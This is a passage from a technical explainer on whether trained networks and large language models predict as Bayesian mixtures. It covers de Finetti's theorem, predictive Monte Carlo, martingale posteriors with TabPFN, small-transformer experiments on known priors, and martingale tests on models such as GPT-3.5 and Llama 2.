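Recovering a whole posterior takes joint predictions of unlimited length. Bruno de Finetti's representation theorem states when they are enough. A predictor is *exchangeable* if the probability it gives to a sequence never depends on the order of the observations, for sequences of every length. The drawer mixture meets this condition. A head and then a tail has probability 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, and so does a tail and then a head. The theorem states that every exchangeable predictor of coin tosses is a mixture of coins. For a sequence with $a$ heads and $b$ tails,

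$$P(x_{1:n}) = \int_0^1 \theta^a (1-\theta)^b \, d\Pi(\theta),$$

and only one prior $\Pi$ satisfies this equation for all sequences.

To see why, suppose the predictor generates a million tosses, of which 800,000 are heads. All orders are equally likely, so the first few tosses behave like draws without replacement from an urn with 800,000 red balls and 200,000 white ones. Removing a few balls hardly changes the proportions, so the draws are almost the same as independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The share of heads varies from run to run, and as the runs grow longer, its distribution approaches the prior.

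The argument needs sequences that can continue forever. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn holding one red and one white. Red–white and white–red each have probability 1/2, so the order doesn't matter, but no mixture of coins can match these probabilities. If heads stands for red, the mixture would have to give two heads probability zero. Its probability of two heads is at least the square of its probability of heads on one toss, here 1/4, because a variance can't be negative.

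Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) state in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that whole generated sequences identify the distribution over a coin's bias, but one-step forecasts after a given past do not. In 1980, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version for data in which order matters. If the probability of a sequence depends only on its first state and on how often each transition between states occurs, and every state keeps recurring, the predictor is a mixture of Markov chains, which are processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

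### Predictive Monte Carlo

De Finetti's theorem suggests a procedure, which Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced in 2020 under the name *predictive Monte Carlo*. For a network that predicts coin tosses, it has four steps:

1. Give the network the tosses observed so far, or nothing at all to recover the prior.
2. Sample a toss from the network's forecast, add it to the input, and continue for several hundred tosses.
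3. Record the share of heads in the completed sequence.
4. Start again from the original input, many times over. The recorded shares are approximate draws from the posterior.

If the network matches the drawer mixture perfectly and the input is one head, the share of heads settles near 0.8 in about 80 percent of the continuations and near 0.2 in the other 20 percent. Each continuation settles because the early sampled tosses shift the later forecasts, just as real tosses would. Sampling from the posterior predictive step by step gives the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as drawing a coin from the posterior and tossing it repeatedly. In a finite continuation, the share only approximates the coin's bias. After 400 tosses of the 0.8 coin, it typically misses 0.8 by about 0.02.

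The same procedure separates noise from ignorance in measurements. In an earlier example, someone who has seen one measurement with variance 1 forecasts the next with variance 2, half from the scatter of measurements and half from not knowing the mean. Averaging a long imagined continuation removes the scatter, so the averages of many continuations have a variance close to 1, which comes from not knowing the mean. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) uses this argument to criticize earlier work on sequence models, most of which examined only one-step forecasts.

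Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, follow de Finetti's view that uncertainty is about observations not yet made, and that the coin's bias is only a summary of a very long record of them. A network trained on sequences then needs no explicit parameter for its output to define a posterior.

### Testing the method on small transformers

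Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, applied predictive Monte Carlo to transformers whose training priors they knew. Their first network had two layers and was trained on tosses of coins whose biases were uniformly distributed. They gave it 32 tosses containing 5 ones and generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each. The correct posterior is Beta(6, 28), with mean 0.18 and standard deviation 0.06, and the histogram of recovered biases followed it closely. With an empty prompt, the histogram was close to the flat prior. They repeated the test on prompts from nine coins, with biases from 0.1 to 0.9.

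Agreement on both the prior and the posterior is stronger evidence than an accurate forecast, because many other posteriors would also give the one-step forecast of 0.18 after this prompt. Earlier studies had compared a network's forecasts with those of various Bayesian reference predictors. Aswadi and colleagues construct a regression problem in which two posteriors have the same mean but different shapes. For one new input, one posterior predicts a single peak and the other predicts two, but their average predictions are the same, so comparing the averages would miss the difference.

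Their main experiments cover three families of tasks.

| | Balls and urns | Linear regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden quantity | Probabilities of 12 outcomes | 8 coefficients | Transition probabilities among 10 states |
| Estimate from a completed sequence | Frequency of each outcome | Least-squares fit | Transition counts, slightly smoothed |
| Prompt length | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Continuation length | 239 | 56 | 400 |

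In each family, they drew a fixed number of tasks from a broad prior and trained a network only on those tasks. They then compared the recovered posterior with the memorizing posterior, which allows only the training tasks, and the generalizing posterior, which allows every task in the broad prior.

With eight training tasks for urns and regression and four for Markov chains, the recovered prior matched the training tasks. After a prompt from one of those tasks, the recovered posterior matched the memorizing reference. The match was looser for Markov chains, where a network with about 100,000 parameters has to track 90 unknown probabilities. With more training tasks, the recovered posteriors moved towards the generalizing reference, a shift that earlier researchers had found in forecasts. For urns, the recovered posteriors showed this shift, but the usual comparison of forecasts on the 16-draw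 prompts did not.

In one test, where the regression prompt came from a task outside the training set, the recovered posterior resembled neither the memorizing nor the generalizing reference. Aswadi and colleagues give two possible explanations and do not know which is right. The network may depart from both references on such prompts, or its generated sequences may violate the conditions under which the samples represent a posterior. The rarity of these prompts in training probably contributes. The noise in the regression data is small, so data from a new task would be extremely unlikely under any of the eight training tasks, and log loss hardly constrains forecasts after such data. A short sequence of draws from a new urn is much less surprising under the training urns, and in the urn experiment the out-of-distribution prompts gave results similar to the others.

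The conditions apply to the network's own distribution over sequences, not to the training data. An exactly exchangeable network would satisfy them, but a trained network is only approximately exchangeable. A weaker condition is the *martingale property*, which requires that sampling one more observation leave the forecast unchanged on average. The drawer mixture has this property. After one head, the forecast is 0.68. Another head, which has probability 0.68, would raise it to 0.765, and a tail, which has probability 0.32, would lower it to 0.5, so the average is still 0.68. Even weaker conditions allow some drift, provided it fades quickly enough. Under any of these conditions, the forecast converges as the continuation gets longer.

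Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their networks and know of no practical test for them. Instead, they compare the recovered distribution with the known correct posterior. If the two match, the procedure has worked whether or not the conditions hold. This argument covers only prompts for which a researcher can already calculate the answer, but the method would be most useful where nobody can. They also trained only one network for each setting, with a single random seed, and call the extension to large language models an open question.

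### Martingale posteriors for tables

In 2023, Edwin Fong, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed a related method that does not require the predictor to be Bayesian. It starts with any rule for predicting the next observation, generates long continuations of the data, and computes the quantity of interest from each completed data set. They called the distribution of these values a *martingale posterior*. If the rule is an exact posterior predictive, the method can recover the ordinary posterior.

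TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data, is a natural candidate for the rule. Trained on synthetic tables to approximate posterior predictive distributions, it fills in a missing column without further training. Its forecasts do not depend on the order of its input rows. But Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, found that it violates the martingale property, so they used it only for the first step and continued with a hand-built rule that has the property.

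Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, used TabPFN for every forecast. Their program copies the input columns of a randomly chosen row, samples an outcome for them from TabPFN's forecast, and adds the new row to the table. It repeats these steps, usually until it has added 500 rows, then fits a regression to the enlarged table and records the coefficients. Running the whole process many times gives many sets of coefficients, which they use to construct a region meant to contain the true values 95 percent of the time.

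The regions were tested on 30 problems, with 100 data sets for each. In the 16 linear-regression problems, they contained the true coefficients between 90 and 100 percent of the time. In four simulated yes-or-no problems, this coverage was only 78 to 91 percent. On real wine data, coverage was 93 percent, compared with 9 percent for a standard Bayesian model with regions of similar size. Some problems needed 1,000 generated rows before the coefficients settled.

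TabPFN also seemed to violate one of the weaker drift conditions, yet the results were mostly stable, and Ng and colleagues conclude that the known conditions are stricter than necessary. Their tests show that the regions are useful to a statistician, but not that they describe a posterior implicit in TabPFN. A region can contain the truth 95 percent of the time without coming from any prior, and if it contains the truth 100 percent of the time when the target is 95, that suggests it is larger than necessary. Ng and colleagues expect a poorer fit for ordinary language models, because the order of examples changes those models' forecasts. Falck and colleagues report violations of the martingale property in several language models.

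### What outputs cannot determine

Even a perfect exchangeable predictor's outputs can't show how it divides weight between hypotheses that make identical predictions. If the drawer held a silver coin and a copper coin, both with a bias of 0.8, no sequence of forecasts about tosses could reveal how much weight each one had, because only their total weight affects the forecasts.

The predictions also do not determine how to divide a mixture into hypotheses. The machine in the earlier example either tosses a fair coin every time or tosses it once and repeats the result forever. Predictive Monte Carlo from an empty prompt would give a share of heads near 0.5 in half of the runs, exactly 1 in a quarter and exactly 0 in a quarter. Those results fit two types of machine, but they fit three equally well: a fair tosser, one that always produces heads and one that always produces tails. One could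 also treat the whole mixture as a single complicated hypothesis. De Finetti's theorem yields a unique prior only because it restricts the hypotheses to coins with fixed biases and independent tosses. For ordinary prose there is no agreed class of this kind, and it isn't clear what quantity to estimate from a long continuation.

Other disagreements are visible only in certain predictions. In Young's example, a hidden bit determines the labels in one region of inputs but has no effect on the labels in the region that supplied all the training data. Continuations that stay in the training region never reveal disagreement about the bit. A joint prediction for two inputs from the other region would reveal it, because the two labels must be equal. But log loss has not constrained a network's joint prediction there if the network has never trained on that region.

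If the network isn't exchangeable, there may be no unique posterior to recover. For example, a network might forecast heads with probability 0.5 at first, 0.68 after a head and 0.40 after a tail. It then gives a head followed by a tail a probability of 0.16 and the reverse order 0.20, whereas any prior over coins gives both orders the same probability. Continuations from the two prompts may settle into different histograms, although Bayes' rule for coins allows only one posterior after one head and one tail. If the share of heads keeps drifting, the histogram also depends on where the researcher stops. Averaging over the orders of the prompt would give a single histogram, but it would describe the averaged procedure, not the network.

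## Do networks trained on known mixtures predict as Bayes' rule says?

Researchers who write the program that generates a network's training data know the hypotheses and the prior. For some families of sources, they can also calculate the correct forecast after any past and measure in bits how far the network's forecast is from it. In such experiments, small networks usually come close to the Bayesian average if each training sequence comes from a freshly drawn hypothesis. They do worse when the hypotheses are hard to tell apart, and a network trained on a long but finite list of tasks can forecast as if it had a different prior from the one used in training.

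### Coins, slot machines and changing sources

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) is an early comparison of small recurrent networks with exact Bayesian solutions. These networks read one observation at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. They were trained on ten prediction tasks, including coin tosses and normally distributed measurements, and on four tasks with two slot machines, with new biases or payout rates drawn every 20 steps. The trained networks' forecasts were "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact Bayesian ones. With the slot machines, several strategies can be equally good, so the researchers compared winnings instead of choices and again found almost no difference.

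They also compared the networks' internal states with those of the exact Bayesian predictor, which for coin tosses needs only the counts of heads and tails. They trained one translator from the network's states to the Bayesian states and another in the opposite direction, then checked whether the translated states gave the right outputs. Translation into Bayesian states worked well, but the reverse was sometimes inaccurate, probably because the counts don't determine the network's state. Heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the same counts but can leave a recurrent network in two different states. If so, the network's memory contains everything the Bayesian forecast needs, plus some useless detail about order. Similar states are weak evidence on their own, because in the slot-machine tasks even untrained networks scored well on state similarity.

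Feder and Urbanke ran the coin test on transformers. They trained one two-layer network on the two coins from the drawer and another on coins whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On new sequences from the drawer, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions exceeded the Bayesian predictor's by 0.0017 bits, with a standard error of 0.0013. They then gave both networks the same sequences from the drawer, and the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For an exact Bayesian predictor, starting with the two-coin prior instead of the uniform one reduces the loss by 2.290 bits. The two networks differed only in their training prior, so this agreement shows that they had learned their priors as well as how to count.

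A source that changes without warning is harder to predict, because the predictor has to average over the possible times of the changes. In one source that Genewein and colleagues used, a sequence of 256 tosses has a 50 percent chance of splitting at its midpoint. If it splits, each half has a 50 percent chance of splitting at its own midpoint, and so on. Every resulting segment gets a new bias. There are about $10^{45}$ ways to split the sequence, but an exact algorithm averages over all of them efficiently.

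Genewein and colleagues trained several types of recurrent network and a transformer, each from ten random starting points. The best network of each type nearly matched the exact algorithm, with the simplest recurrent design slightly behind. On a second source with a different rule for the changes, every network from every starting point matched almost exactly. They then took the networks trained on the midpoint rule and tested them on sequences with changes at uniformly random times. The networks that had fitted the midpoint rule best seemed to do worst, which would be expected if they had learned that rule as a prior. The gap between each type and the exact algorithm also widened on sequences longer than those in training, up to 4,096 tosses.

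### Hypotheses too numerous to list

In one of Feder and Urbanke's harder sources, each symbol stands for a pair, like a playing card with one of two colours and one of eight numbers. The colour and the number follow separate Markov chains. The network receives only an arbitrary label for each pair, one of 16, and both the chains and the assignment of labels to pairs change with every sequence. A predictor that works out the assignment must learn 58 free probabilities, compared with 240 for one that treats the labels as unrelated.

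The exact Bayesian predictor averages over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments. Not knowing the assignment adds 27.5 bits to its total log loss over 1,024 predictions, almost all of the 27.95 bits needed to specify one assignment. A network of this size cannot go through the assignments one by one. Feder and Urbanke suggest that it must instead infer the grouping from how similar the labels' successors are, which takes several stages of processing.

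The table gives results from two training runs for each network. The middle column is the regret on the next symbol relative to a predictor that knows the true chains and assignment.

| Predictor | Regret after 1,024 symbols (bits) | Total loss above exact Bayes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 0.038 | 0 |
| 8 layers | 0.040 and 0.040 | 9.6 and 8.5 |
| 4 layers | 0.107 and 0.056 | 89 and 37 |
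| 2 layers | 0.128 and 0.120 | 100 and 99 |

The two-layer networks did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs, which has a regret of 0.124 bits at the same point. The networks had trained on 25.6 million sequences, four times as many as at first, and the extra training lowered their regret by only about 0.014 bits. The two four-layer runs had the same design and amount of training, so their different results came from the random starting point and training sequences. The eight-layer networks also followed a different learning schedule, so depth may not account for all of their advantage.

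The regret after 1,024 symbols is a lenient test of averaging, because by then the posterior has usually concentrated on the right assignment, leaving little to average. After 256 symbols, when several assignments still carry weight, the eight-layer networks' gaps to the exact forecast were 0.025 and 0.022 bits, at least ten times as large as after 1,024. The networks were thus less accurate at the point where disagreement among the hypotheses had more effect on the forecast.

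Another experiment pooled three families of sources with 64 symbols each, in equal proportions and without labels. In the first family, symbols are pairs with a fixed assignment. In the second, each symbol's successors have their own unrelated probabilities, and in the third, an unknown popularity ranking influences what follows every symbol. After four symbols, 1.48 of the 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the family remain, so all three still matter to the correct forecast. Their disagreement about the fifth symbol, measured as mutual information, is 0.073 bits. The four-layer networks' losses exceeded the correct mixture's by only 0.005 and 0.003 bits. Comparisons later in the sequence are less certain, because computing the exact mixture takes a great deal of computation and Feder and Urbanke estimated it for only 64 sequences per family.

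They also prove that unlimited data would not always identify the family, because the second and third families can generate the same transition probabilities. Once a predictor knows those probabilities, both families imply the same forecasts, so the remaining uncertainty about the family doesn't affect the output.

### Making the same mistakes

A network could match the Bayesian loss on ordinary test sequences by using some other good method. Unfamiliar sequences distinguish the two better, because a Bayesian predictor with the wrong hypotheses makes errors that we can calculate from its prior in advance.

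In one such test, Feder and Urbanke took a network trained with a fixed assignment of labels to pairs and scrambled the labels. The Bayesian predictor still treats each label as the pair it used to stand for. The two parts of a symbol then no longer move independently, but every hypothesis in the prior requires them to, so more data cannot remove the error. Feder and Urbanke calculated from the chains' probabilities that the Bayesian predictor's regret should approach 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols it was 2.299 bits, and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309. The divergence between their full forecasts was below 0.005 bits, so they were making nearly the same errors. The match was much worse early on, with the transformer's regret 0.209 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's after 32 symbols, though four-layer networks cut this gap to about 0.062 bits.

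The table compares this result with three others, all in bits per symbol.

| Quantity | Exact Bayes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Regret with scrambled labels | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra regret after both chains change | 0.355 | 0.350 |
| Gain over a uniform forecast after a new symbol | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Gain from using the order of the symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

In the second test, the source switched to new chains after 256 symbols. The Bayesian predictor assumes that sources never change, so it keeps counting the old evidence, and the transformer adapted just as slowly. The third row concerns forecasts made when a symbol appears for the first time. Nothing in the sequence yet shows what follows that symbol, but in the family with a popularity ranking, the successors of other symbols provide a clue. In a family where they provide none, the correct forecast is uniform, and a transformer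 trained on that family gave an almost uniform one. For the last row, Feder and Urbanke trained a second transformer on shuffled sequences, so that it could learn how common the symbols were but not which tended to follow which. After 64 symbols, the ordinary transformer's advantage over this one was almost the same as that of exact Bayes over a Bayesian predictor that uses only frequencies.

The network matched the Bayesian forecast less closely on a coin that was not in the drawer. Feder and Urbanke gave the network trained on the drawer tosses of a 0.4 coin, which mirrors the earlier example with a 0.6 coin. The exact Bayesian forecast settles at 0.2 and has an extra loss of 0.151 bits per toss. The network's extra loss after 256 tosses was 0.130 bits, about what a constant forecast of 0.21 would give. A 0.4 coin produces about 102 heads in 256 tosses, while the 0.2 coin averages 51, with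 a standard deviation of 6. Almost certainly, then, no training sequence looked like this one, and log loss had hardly constrained the network's forecast for it.

### Which networks can do it

The design of the network matters too. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compared four network designs on three kinds of task.

The first task uses a secret code that replaces each of 20 symbols with another, one to one. The network sees the code revealed one symbol at a time and predicts the next replacement. If 15 replacements are known, each of the other five symbols has probability 0.2. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ codes and each sequence has a new one, so the network can't memorize them. The second task uses a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol from each. This one has five states, and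 each sequence starts with a description of its move and symbol probabilities. The third task tests recall. The network reads 16 pairs of symbols and must then complete one of them given its first half.

For the first two tasks, the table gives the average difference in bits between the entropy of the network's forecast and the correct entropy, and for recall it gives the share of correct answers. An LSTM is a common recurrent network, and Mamba is a newer one in which the current input controls how the memory changes.

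| Network | Secret code | Hidden Markov model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

A transformer tuned for the hidden Markov model had an error of 0.000075 bits. Two forecasts can have the same entropy and still differ, as forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 for heads do, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. They found an average divergence of about 0.001 bits for new symbols in the code task. The feed-forward network received the whole past as input and still failed, so access to the past is not enough for Bayesian prediction.

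Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can add up evidence about something fixed, such as a code, but cannot track a hidden state that changes. This is hard to reconcile with Genewein and colleagues' results, in which LSTMs matched the exact algorithm on coins with changing biases and were among the best networks on longer sequences. The explanation may be that the coin experiments used the same rule for changes in every sequence from a given source, while the hidden Markov task required the network to read a new set of rules each time. Agarwal and colleagues also say that their results show only what each design achieved with standard training and don't establish the limits of what it could do.

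Statisticians already use such networks as calculating tools. In 2022, Samuel Müller and co-authors introduced *prior-data fitted networks*, the family of transformers that includes TabPFN. These networks learn a prior from artificial data, and a single pass through the network can then replace a slow Bayesian calculation for each new data set. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) report in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* that Müller and co-authors found the networks' 95 percent intervals virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones for *Gaussian process regression*, a method that fits smooth curves to noisy measurements.

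Kang and colleagues show how a transformer could carry out this calculation. For Gaussian process regression with fixed settings, the posterior predictive is a normal distribution, and finding its mean and variance requires solving systems of linear equations. They choose attention weights by hand so that each layer performs one step of an iterative solution. In the simplest case there is one measurement of 10, the unknown quantity has a prior mean of 0, and the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. The correct forecast is 5. If $u$ is the current estimate and the step size is 0.4, each layer computes

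$$u_{\text{new}} = u - 0.4\,u + 0.4\,(10 - u).$$

Starting from 0, the successive estimates are 4, 4.8 and 4.96, so each layer divides the error by five. In general, the error in the mean and variance falls exponentially with the number of layers. A final feed-forward part converts these two numbers into probabilities for a series of intervals.

This proves that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. Kang and colleagues also trained transformers of this kind, and the transformers' errors likewise fell as layers were added. On data sets larger than any in training, networks with normalized attention weights remained stable, while those without them failed. A prior-data fitted network's predictions of house prices in Sacramento closely matched a standard Gaussian process calculation, except in areas with no nearby sales.

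### Networks that ignore their list of tasks

Nearly all of these experiments drew a new hypothesis for every training sequence. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed list of hypotheses from a normal distribution and reused them throughout training. Each hypothesis, called a task, is a set of eight numbers that determines how an output depends on an input, which is also eight numbers. Each sequence contains 16 inputs with noisy outputs from one task, and the network forecasts each output from the examples before it. The penalty was squared error instead of log loss, so the ideal forecast is the mean of the posterior predictive.

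The two reference predictors are again a memorizing predictor, which allows only the listed tasks, and a generalizing predictor, which allows every task in the normal distribution. The generalizing predictor gives the same estimate as *ridge regression*, a least-squares fit that shrinks the estimated numbers towards zero. The generalizing predictor does best on new tasks, but its training loss is higher than the memorizing predictor's for any finite list.

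With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the networks performed like the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With longer lists, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then varied the number of training sequences for each list and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more training brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor. Above it, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression, although memorizing would have lowered the loss further.

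The memorizing predictor still has an advantage at that length. Under the normal prior, the 16 examples carry about 22 bits of information about the task, and picking out one of 32,768 tasks takes only 15 bits. By the end of a sequence, the memorizing predictor can usually identify the task exactly, while ridge regression still has to estimate it.

Generalization can also be temporary. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed two-layer transformers through training on lists of tasks of different lengths. For lists of intermediate length, the error on new tasks fell and then rose, as Panwar and co-authors had noticed in 2024. The networks approached ridge regression before moving towards the memorizing predictor. To check this without choosing the two reference predictors beforehand, Carroll and colleagues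 collected the outputs of all the networks throughout training and found the main directions in which they varied. The direction with the second most variation corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and memorizing.

If generalization is sometimes temporary, the threshold might only reflect how long the researchers trained. Raventós and colleagues have some evidence on this from smaller networks. With up to about 1,000 tasks, the number of steps a network took to get closest to ridge regression roughly doubled each time the list of tasks became four times as long. With longer lists, the networks were still approaching ridge regression after two million steps, when this pattern predicts they should have stopped. Raventós and colleagues take the break in the pattern as a sign that training works differently above the threshold. This is reasonable evidence, but the networks could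 still move away from ridge regression with further training.

Memorizing has a lower loss, so the puzzle is why the networks generalize first. Carroll and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. They borrow it from a theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights, in which the posterior favours the kind of solution with the smallest value of

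$$n L + \lambda \ln n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity, roughly how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss that low. The first term grows faster than the second, so the favored solution shifts from simple to accurate as $n$ increases. If memorizing had an average loss 0.001 lower than that of ridge regression and a complexity 100 higher, it would become the favored solution after about 1.4 million examples.

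Gradient descent produces one setting of the weights rather than a posterior over them, so the theory applies to trained networks only by analogy. Carroll and colleagues tested the explanation by estimating the complexity of their networks, and they report that the estimates support it. Limited capacity may also matter. Raventós and colleagues found that more layers or larger vectors raised the threshold, while penalizing large weights during training lowered it. Their main network has roughly 4,000 feed-forward units for each position in the sequence, too few to give each of 32,768 tasks its own unit, though it might approximate the memorizing predictor with fewer units than tasks.

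### Bayesian under which prior?

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it differs from Bayesian prediction with a prior limited to the tasks on the list. Ridge regression is also an exact Bayesian predictor, with the normal distribution as its prior. Tests with predictive Monte Carlo showed a similar shift in the posteriors recovered from networks' outputs.

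A critic may reply that calling a network Bayesian adds nothing to a description of what it does, because a suitable prior can make any forecaster Bayesian. Any set of step-by-step forecasts defines a distribution over whole sequences. If we treat that distribution as a single hypothesis and give it a prior weight of one, Bayes' rule returns the same forecasts. For example, a network that always forecasts 0.6 is a perfect Bayesian that is certain the coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads.

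The objection is correct if researchers can choose the hypotheses after seeing the forecasts. In Feder and Urbanke's experiments, the training program fixes the hypotheses and the prior, and the Bayesian losses follow from these alone. With the two-coin prior, the network might have saved 1 bit instead of 2.29. With scrambled labels, it might have learned the new assignment and done much better than the Bayesian predictor. Either outcome would have contradicted the Bayesian account, but the actual results agreed with it closely.

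Proposals that the network has some other prior can also be tested. The results for the 0.4 coin don't fit the obvious one, that the network trained on the drawer gives a little weight to coins near 0.4. The evidence for a 0.4 coin over a 0.2 coin grows by 0.15 bits per toss on average, so the weight on coins near 0.4 should increase and the network's advantage over the two-coin predictor should widen. Instead, the advantage peaked at 0.039 bits after 97 tosses and had shrunk to 0.021 bits after 256. Some other prior could still be constructed to fit the results, as is always the case.

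The normal prior in the regression experiments is a better candidate. The tasks on the list came from this distribution, and it accounts for the network's forecasts on both old and new tasks. This fit does not explain why the network uses the normal prior when its training data contain only tasks on the list.

An ideal statistician who considered both the list of tasks and the simpler account of the training distribution would be certain of the list long before training ended. The main networks trained on 128 million sequences. With 32,768 tasks, knowing the list reduces log loss by about 7 bits per sequence, or some 900 million bits in total, while writing down the list precisely enough takes only 2 or 3 million bits. Uncertainty about the training distribution therefore doesn't justify the network's preference for the simpler account.

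One way to keep the Bayesian description is to treat the untrained architecture as a prior over predictors, as Feder and Urbanke propose. Under this prior, a predictor is complex if few settings of the weights come close to it. The memorizing predictor might then be hundreds of times more complex for a transformer than as a plain written list. If this account is right, a network's remaining gap should shrink in proportion to the amount of training when the network can represent the ideal predictor, and level off when it can't. In the experiment with hidden assignments, doubling the training of an eight-layer network cut its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, while quadrupling the training of a two-layer network only cut its gap from 0.105 to 0.091 bits.

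But nobody can yet calculate how complex a given predictor is for a transformer. Carroll and colleagues' complexity estimates are a partial substitute, but they require an already trained network. Treating the architecture as a prior therefore lets us describe the preference for ridge regression in Bayesian terms, but it would not have let us predict where the threshold would be.

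## Do large language models predict as Bayesian mixtures?

The optimality theorem still applies to pretraining, under the conditions given earlier, even though people wrote the training text rather than sampling it from a list of hypotheses with known prior weights. The ideal forecast is the true probability of the next token given the text so far, which equals a posterior-weighted average over whatever hidden facts shaped the text. These facts may include a page's author, language, subject and purpose, and researchers could divide them into hypotheses in many ways.

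Nobody can calculate that probability for ordinary prose. Researchers can measure a model's log loss on human text, but they don't know the text's entropy, so they can't tell how much of the loss a better predictor would avoid. Instead, they look for patterns that a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should show, or give the model problems whose answers they can calculate.

### A prompt as evidence about a hidden concept

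GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, can complete a pattern from examples. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although OpenAI didn't explicitly train it to learn from examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that pretraining on coherent documents is enough to produce this ability. In the paper's theory, each document has a hidden *concept*, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. To predict later sentences well, a model must infer the concept from earlier ones, and it can use the same inference to find the concept that the examples in a prompt share.

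Each concept is a hidden Markov model, and the forecast after a prompt is the posterior predictive with the concepts as hypotheses. But prompts don't look like documents. A biography moves from nationality to occupation, while the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable under every concept, and they might count most heavily against the right one. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still becomes the most probable if the average example provides more evidence for it than a jump can provide against it. Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by 3 bits, and each jump counts against it by at most 2. Ten examples then multiply the odds in its favour by at least 1,000. Longer examples help because every extra token can carry evidence.

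When this condition holds, the model's top answer approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. The theorem also requires that the prompt's concept be one of those that generated the pretraining data, and that the separator between examples, such as a line break, not favour a rival concept too strongly. Most importantly, it assumes that the model matches the pretraining distribution exactly. It therefore shows that a perfect predictor of such text would learn from examples, but not that GPT-3 is close to being one.

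Xie and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 generated documents, about 10 million tokens in all, drawn from five equally likely concepts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts of 64 examples, each ten tokens long, a 4-layer transformer chose the right answer 60 percent of the time, a 12-layer one 81 percent, and a 16-layer one 85 percent. An LSTM reached 96 percent. The two larger transformers had the same log loss on pretraining documents, so pretraining loss did not determine how well they handled prompts. This fits the earlier point that log loss hardly constrains forecasts after rare pasts.

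Networks trained on a single concept or on random transitions between tokens did not improve with more examples. A network trained on the original five concepts also failed on prompts from five new ones, as would a Bayesian predictor that gave the new concepts no prior weight. But the experiment measured accuracy, and methods other than Bayesian averaging can produce accurate answers. Feder and Urbanke's comparisons of full forecasts, in bits, are stronger evidence about small networks.

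Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. Sensitivity to order is compatible with the Bayesian account, because a hidden Markov model carries its state from one example to the next, so even the exact forecast can depend on their order.

### Forecasts that drift

Researchers can test the martingale property without knowing the model's prior. Falck and colleagues turned the property into two checks on data that a language model generates to continue a prompt. The average of the next observation should equal the average of an observation many steps later, and the covariance between two generated observations should be the same however far apart they are. For the drawer mixture before any tosses, for example, the covariance at every distance is 0.09, which is the variance of the bias.

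In 2024 they applied these checks to Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The prompts contained 50 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Over continuations of 25 tosses, most results fell within the 95 percent range for a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, results fell outside that range more often. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed over continuations of 50 numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were patient records written in words.

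Falck and colleagues also examined how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin fell as the prompts grew longer. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it fell more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after short prompts. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

That conclusion is too broad if a Bayesian may hold hypotheses other than coins with fixed biases. Patterns in human text can change partway through, as when a list ends or an author changes the subject. For a similar case with coins, suppose a predictor assigns a 1 percent chance, before each toss, to the coin being swapped for a new one with a bias anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the correct forecast is about 0.66 for the 25th toss from now and 0.57 for the 100th. An exact Bayesian with this hypothesis would fail the martingale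 test, and more clearly over longer continuations, as the language models did.

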